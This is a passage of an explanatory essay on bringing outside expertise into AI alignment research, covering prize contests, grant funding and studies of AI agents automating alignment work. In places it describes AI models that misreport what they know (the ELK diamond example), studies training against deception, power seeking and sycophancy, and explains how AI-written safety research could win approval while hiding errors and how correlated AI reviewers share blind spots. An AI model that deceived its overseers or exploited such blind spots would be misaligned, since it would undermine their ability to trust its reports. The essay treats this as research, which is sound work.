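The best-known evidence in favour of outsiders comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies offer prizes for solutions to scientific problems. *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2010) studied 166 of these problems, most of which the companies' own scientists had tried and failed to solve. Entrants solved 49 of them, or 30%. Entrants also rated how far each problem was from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each additional point of distance was associated with about a 3 percentage point higher chance of winning.

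One company's research team could not work out the significance of a pathology it had seen during a toxicology study, even after consulting specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods common in her own field. This fully counts as importing a toolkit, and the company had not expected the answer to come from crystallography. Such cases were not unusual, as almost three-quarters of the winners based their entries at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed.

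However, these outsiders chose which problems to work on. On average, about 240 people read a problem's full description and only 10 submitted a solution. People who saw no use for their toolkit didn't enter, so the result shows the benefit of letting thousands of people check whether they already have something that fits, not that a randomly chosen outsider would do better than an insider.

A later survey of 230 entrants on the same website, *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity* (Acar and van den Ende, 2016), found almost no relationship between winning and how far an entrant's expertise was from the problem. Outsiders and insiders both did best when they put in many hours, with outsiders drawing on only a few areas of knowledge and insiders drawing on a wide range. The data are correlational and rely on entrants' descriptions of their own work. Still, they fit the idea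 that insiders can import some of the tools themselves, and they suggest that an outsider should concentrate on one alignment problem instead of studying the whole field.

### Why a solution has to be checkable

InnoCentive's staff help each company write a two- or three-page description of its problem, with explicit criteria for success. For example, one company wanted a stabiliser for an enzyme at high pH, and a chemist can test whether a proposed one works. Without such a test, inviting more people can make a contest worse.

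Suppose 200 people enter and two have a real solution. If the judges accept 90% of real solutions and 5% of bad entries, they will choose on average 1.8 real solutions and 9.9 bad ones, so about 15% of the winners will be real. If a laboratory test lets through only one bad entry in 1,000, about 90% of the winners will be real. A wider call brings in more people who might have the answer, but also more plausible mistakes, and judges who can't test the entries have no good way to tell them apart.

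### The prize for eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, offered prizes for ways to get a model to report what it knows. In ARC's standard example, an AI system guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the camera show a false picture, the AI may know that the diamond is gone. The obvious method, training the AI on questions whose answers people already know, could fail because the AI could learn to say what a person watching the camera would believe. Those answers would score perfectly in training but be wrong when the picture is false.

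ARC judged each proposal by looking for a counterexample, a way for training to succeed and still produce a misleading model. This is a fairly clear standard for an alignment problem, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that a method is safe.

ARC's ELK contest attracted 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, $274,000 in total. The awards were for promising ideas, not for a solution. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the organisers, but most explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and the proposals were more alike than the organisers had expected. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one reader described two rough ideas that the organisers thought their existing counterexamples already covered.

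ARC's contest is weak evidence about outsiders, because the organisers advertised it on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, whose readers already follow alignment. This may partly explain why the entries were similar. But the contest showed that people outside the small group working on the problem could contribute. For example, Holden Karnofsky, who was known for running a foundation, would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board.

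Entrants could also build on each other's ideas, unlike those on InnoCentive, who work in secret. One winner quoted in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* thought they would have been half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and proposed giving him a quarter of the prize. The winner based this on the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which they could join. If Viteri joins second, he raises the chance of the idea from 50% to 100%, adding 50 percentage points. If he joins first, he adds nothing, because his comment alone doesn't produce the idea, so his average is 25 points. Sharing credit this way gives a specialist a reason to publish a partial idea that an insider could finish.

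### What has the Alignment Project funded?

The Alignment Project, UK AISI's £27 million fund, is the largest test so far of an open call in this field. Its notice on the government's grants website invited "researchers across many fields who may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

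One of the 60 projects is a clear import from economics. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules that lead people with their own aims and private information to a good outcome. They are also studying what an AI system should remember. A developer can make an AI system forget a conversation, which an employer can't do with a worker, so the problem may lead to new economics as well as safer systems.

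In another project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Today's methods can lead to any of several solutions, and developers can't easily predict which. If the new method works on large models, they might be able to steer training away from misaligned solutions. Other grants went to people much closer to the field, including LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

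The fund announced its awards in February 2026, so it is too early to know whether any will lead to a breakthrough. UK AISI had planned to open another round in the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. The gap between rounds matters more for outsiders, who may need a rejection and some feedback before they can write a good proposal.

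The selection process may also have worked against outsiders. The first stage removed about seven in eight applications, while more than half of those shortlisted received funding. UK AISI's team helped only shortlisted applicants improve their plans, so a physicist with a useful method but a naive description of alignment would probably have been rejected before getting any help. UK AISI could check this by comparing how applicants from different disciplines did at each stage.

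### Do reviewers mark down unusual proposals?

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016) examined 18,476 proposals to a major Australian research fund. The more distant the fields a proposal combined, the less likely it was to succeed, even after they allowed for its main field, the number of collaborators and the type of institution. The medical-school experiment mentioned earlier (Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl, 2016) had a stronger design because it randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. It also found lower scores for highly novel proposals, and reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise.

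Reviewers may have good reasons to prefer conventional work, since the pivot penalty suggests that proposals from outsiders may be weaker on average. Randomly assigning reviewers can show how their expertise affects scores, but it can't separate a proposal's novelty from its faults, because every reviewer sees both. The Australian data can't separate them either, since nobody knows how the rejected projects would have turned out.

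A funder could test whether its reviewers are biased against novel projects by tracking the projects it funds. If 12% of the novel projects that scored 7 out of 10 later produce an important result, compared with 8% of the conventional projects with the same score, reviewers probably scored the novel ones too low. If the rates are equal, the lower scores for novel projects may have been fair. Alignment funders would need to pool many years of grants to detect a difference of this size.

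Review panels can avoid rejecting proposals for faults that are easy to fix. Suppose a complexity theorist gives a proposal 9 for its mathematics, and an alignment researcher gives it 4 because it misdescribes how developers train models. Its average of 6.5 puts it below a safer project with two 7s. But one conversation might fix the misdescription, whereas a flaw in the central theorem could make the project fail. A panel should therefore have a reviewer from each field, ask each to judge the part they understand, and let the applicant reply before it ranks the proposals. If the alignment reviewer objects that the result would be useless even if the mathematics worked, the low score should stand.

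### How to write a problem for outsiders

"How can people supervise AI systems smarter than they are?" is a poor question for a contest because entrants would disagree about what it means and judges could not recognise an answer. A complexity theorist could do more with a precise version. For instance, the organisers might specify what the judge in a debate can compute and how much of the argument the judge can read, then ask for a protocol that lets an honest debater win, or a proof that none exists. Other theorists could check either result.

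Experimental problems can be just as clear. An organiser could train 20 models, give ten of them the same kind of hidden aim, and ask statisticians to identify the ten from the models' internal activity. Guessing would get about half right. The organiser should keep back more models with different aims for the final test, since entrants might otherwise find an accidental trace of how the first group was trained.

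A good problem statement also explains which approaches have failed and why, so that outsiders don't repeat them. But a long list of failures could lead newcomers to adopt the field's existing assumptions, so organizers could publish the problem first and release the list after people have sent in a page of initial ideas. Someone from the target discipline should read the statement before publication, because an alignment researcher may not notice which words mean something else to an economist or a physicist.

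The hardest part is making sure the precise problem still matters. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind argued that many theoretical alignment proposals remain disconnected from experimental work, and discussed how to make theory more useful to people who run experiments. An organiser can guard against this by asking, before the contest opens, what an AI developer would do differently with a correct answer. If nobody can say, the problem probably needs more work by insiders before it goes to outsiders.

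## Can AI systems now do the importing?

AI systems can already find a method in one field and use it on a problem in another, at least in mathematics, where people can check the result. In alignment, their clearest successes so far have come from methods the field already uses. If they become good at importing methods into alignment too, alignment teams will have less reason to recruit outsiders.

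Developers train language models on text from nearly every field, so an alignment researcher no longer has to meet a complexity theorist to learn that somebody has studied how a weak judge can question a stronger arguer. The researcher can ask a model, then have it restate the method in alignment terms and explain the difficult parts. This makes matching and translation easier. It also helps insiders learn a toolkit faster, which favours training them over hiring specialists. In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that AI makes it easier to move ideas between fields by putting specialised vocabularies into a common form. The paper offers a theoretical framework and no new data, and Ghafouri expects the benefit only if people treat the AI's output as raw material instead of accepting it as is.

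### A proof that borrowed from number theory

An early example came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had believed for decades that square grids were close to the best arrangement.

If one unit is five grid steps, a point in the middle of a large grid has 12 others exactly one unit away. Four are in the same row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². The model's proof replaces the grid with points from number fields, which are systems of numbers made by extending the ordinary fractions to include the roots of a polynomial. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) explain that the proof starts by finding a large set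 of numbers of magnitude 1 in such a field. Two points that differ by one of these numbers are exactly one unit apart, so a large set gives each point many others at that distance. The proof uses algebraic number theory to determine how large the set can be.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the mathematician Will Sawin estimates the gain at about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles. After 100 doublings, that compounds to about 2.7 times as many pairs, whereas Erdős had expected almost no gain.

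This import went through all four steps. The model made the match and the translation, and mathematicians checked the proof and adopted the approach. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians puzzled over a famous problem for 80 years* reports that Sawin used the approach to find a better arrangement, and that Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

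The toolkit did not come from a very distant field, though. Noga Alon has said that problems like this one are closely connected to deep questions in number theory, and even the count of 12 partners depends on a fact about whole numbers. The example also relies on a valid proof to settle whether the translation worked, and alignment often lacks a test like that.

### 1,601 methods for ten failures

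In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on ten alignment failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and shared the score with the other four. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data.

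Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, which favors methods that raise scores on every benchmark. For example, a method that closes 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05 of the three gaps has an ordinary average of 0.32 but a geometric mean of 0.22.

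The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods probably weakened other abilities somewhat. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten, by about 10 to 12 points in five cases, though each drop was within the test's margin of error.

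In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. With only about 2,400 training examples, it reached an audit score of 65% in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. So these methods may also be useful for commercial models.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced AI safety researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

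The comparison favored the agents. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck raised it somewhat. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging other abilities. A person who could see one bad result and fix the problem might have done much better.

Starting from human ideas didn't help the agents either. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, 30 runs that each began with a human idea performed about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But the people who supplied the ideas were insiders who had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The result suggests that agents don't need an insider's advice on problems like these, but it provides little evidence about whether advice from a distant field, such as statistical physics or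 algebraic geometry, would help.

### Why were the methods so alike?

Although the agents could search the web freely, they used very similar methods for a given failure. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, mostly a technique that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. That technique relies on the Bradley–Terry rule, which RLHF had already imported.

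Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each failure. The design of the search may also have contributed. Before the agents began, four other AI agents surveyed earlier work. They covered general methods of safety training, methods for the particular failure, its causes and measurement, and recent adjacent work. None was assigned to search distant fields. The study therefore shows what agents do by default, and agents with different instructions might import more.

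More varied methods did not go with better performance. Across the ten failures, the variety of methods stayed roughly flat or fell slightly during a run while the best score kept rising. Chen and colleagues also tried to add variety on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help, by giving each of five agents a different human idea to start from. These agents began with a wider range of methods than a team that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and the teams with no human idea finished highest.

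Access to the right technique still mattered a great deal. In one experiment on sycophancy, agents that could only train the model on example answers closed at most 4.5% of the gap, even though they could build any examples they wanted. Agents that could also train the model to stay close to the predictions of a frozen copy of itself closed up to 18.7%. Agents with no restrictions reached 26.4% by also shifting the model's internal activity away from sycophancy. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large. Machine learning researchers already used all these techniques, so the experiment supports recombining nearby tools more than importing distant ones.

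### What happens when agents have to be original?

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search on sycophancy and power seeking, but let agents train a model only with surprising methods. An AI judge with web access rated from 1 to 100 how surprising each proposal would be to a researcher who knew the literature, and a method had to score above 60. The table compares the winning methods with those from the ordinary search.

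| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty score of human ideas | 36 | 41 |
| Novelty score of the usual winner | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty score of the winner under the new rule | 64 | 66 |
| Benchmark results compared with the usual winner | Better | About the same |
| Open-ended audit compared with the usual winner | Worse | Much better |

The rule guarantees much of the rise in novelty, because agents could not test anything the judge found predictable. The more useful finding is that methods above the threshold could still match or beat ordinary ones on the benchmarks. Agents evidently had more original ideas than they normally tried.

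In the audit, another AI system tried to draw out the bad behaviour, with mixed results. The novel method for power seeking was far safer than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy was barely better than no training. There was only one run for each behaviour, so the difference could be luck. It would also fit the finding by Wang and colleagues that highly novel papers have more successes and more failures.

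Greater risk is worth taking if someone can measure the results. Suppose an ordinary method cuts a failure by 50%, and a novel one is equally likely to cut it by 20% or by 80%. Both average 50%. A team that tries both and keeps the better one gets 50% half the time and 80% the other half, an average of 65%. If the team can't tell which is better and picks at random, it still averages only 50%. Measurements can also mislead, as in the sycophancy case, where anyone choosing by the benchmarks would have picked the method that did worse in the audit.

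The novelty score also doesn't measure distance between fields. Researchers may find an odd combination of two machine-learning techniques more surprising than an import from economics. A more direct test would require each proposal to use a result from outside machine learning, and have a specialist check whether the result was used correctly.

### Does AI make research more varied?

Economists disagree about whether AI will encourage distant combinations. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but are more valuable when they work. Their key assumption is that AI helps with all combinations but helps proportionally more with distant ones. In their simulation, the rate of success is:

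p = p₀ · exp(−βd / (λ₀ + λα))

Here d is the distance between the ideas and α is the share of research tasks that AI performs. The other symbols are constants. If β is 1 and more automation raises λ₀ + λα from 1 to 2, the success rate becomes about 1.65 times as high for ideas at a distance of 1 and about 4.5 times as high at a distance of 3.

Even with this assumption, more automation can lead firms to combine more closely related ideas. At first, they combine more distant ideas because these have become easier to use. But AI also helps their rivals, so each innovation earns profits for a shorter time before a better one replaces it. A successful distant combination makes this worse because it opens up more opportunities for others. Past a certain level of automation, this effect can outweigh the benefit of distant ideas being easier to use.

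An alignment nonprofit doesn't depend on monopoly profits, so it has less reason to retreat to safer projects. The assumption that AI helps most with distant ideas matters more for alignment, and the model doesn't test it. The pattern is different in two models by Gans that Bazzichi and colleagues describe, where moderately capable AI makes scientists more incremental and only very capable AI pushes them towards novel work.

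*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) analysed 1.1 million papers from 2004 to 2024 and offers limited support for the idea that AI can do the importing. Papers that used AI were 16.1 percentage points more likely than other papers in the same field and year to be in the top tenth for unusual combinations of cited journals. The difference was 19.1 points for papers that applied existing AI models unmodified. AI papers were only 5 points more likely to introduce a new term that other papers later used.

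However, these papers used AI as a research method, for example to classify images or make predictions. A radiologist who uses a neural network to read scans will probably cite both medical journals and machine-learning conferences, and that alone can make the reference list unusual. In such cases, a person imported AI as the toolkit. Alignment researchers already work with machine learning, so using more of it would add little of this kind of novelty. The study also only compares existing papers, so it can't show that AI caused the difference.

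Evidence on whole fields is less encouraging. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues that found scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that AI adoption narrowed the range of topics studied by 4.63%. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that AI-assisted grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health are more likely to win funding but less distinctive.

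Individual papers can become more unusual while a field becomes narrower. If 100 research groups apply the same neural network to their own data, each paper may contain an atypical combination, but the groups have explored only one idea between them. The agents' methods for sycophancy show something similar on a small scale.

AI can also lead researchers to neglected subjects. Bazzichi and colleagues describe a study by Hill and Stein of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on those with known structures. AlphaFold2 supplied missing information, whereas an AI that works best where data are already plentiful may draw researchers to crowded topics.

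### Problems without a benchmark

Agents that work by improving a score need a benchmark, and one benchmark may not be enough. Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single benchmark on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it processes. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other prompt-injection benchmarks, so on one of them the model got worse. Many of alignment's hardest problems, such as eliciting what a model knows when nobody can check the answer, don't have even one good benchmark.

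In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety research on such problems, even without trying to deceive anyone. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear test of success. They worry most about fuzzy tasks where people's judgement is systematically wrong. Training an agent on that judgement teaches it to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people miss.

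One of their examples is steering a body of research, which includes deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing and whether the research is broad enough. Choosing which toolkit to import is this kind of task. An agent could write an excellent case for using category theory to model deception, and a reader who knows no category theory could judge it by little except how convincing it sounds.

Asking several AI systems to check one another helps less than it seems to. Suppose each of five AI reviewers misses a certain kind of flaw in a translation 20% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 times. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, they will all miss it about 10% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect such shared weaknesses because agents often have the same training data or are copies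 of the same model. Human reviewers share biases too, but a specialist trained in another field is likely to make different mistakes.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more optimistic about the part of alignment that resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Some imports belong to this part, such as computational mechanics, which led to a prediction that researchers could test by experiment. AI systems could safely suggest many imports of this kind, because a bad one would do little worse than produce a failed experiment. An import that redefines what it means for an AI system to be aligned would be much harder to check.

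Specialists may therefore become more useful for checking an import than for supplying it. An algebraic geometer could spend a week checking whether an AI system had applied a theorem where its assumptions don't hold, without joining the team. Resolution already divides the labour in a similar way on singular learning theory, where mathematicians chose the toolkit and AI agents proved its central theorem. A team with no specialist contacts might accept a convincing mistake, especially if its agents propose hundreds of imports and only a few are good.

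Alignment researchers could use past cases to test how well AI systems choose methods to import. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on research problems whose solutions appeared after the agents' training data ends. To test importing, researchers could describe a problem later solved with a method from another field and ask for a ranked list of the 20 most promising methods to borrow. If the right method is usually near the top, a team could try the first few itself. If it is usually missing or ranked below many plausible alternatives, the team would still need someone who knows the other field well enough to find it.
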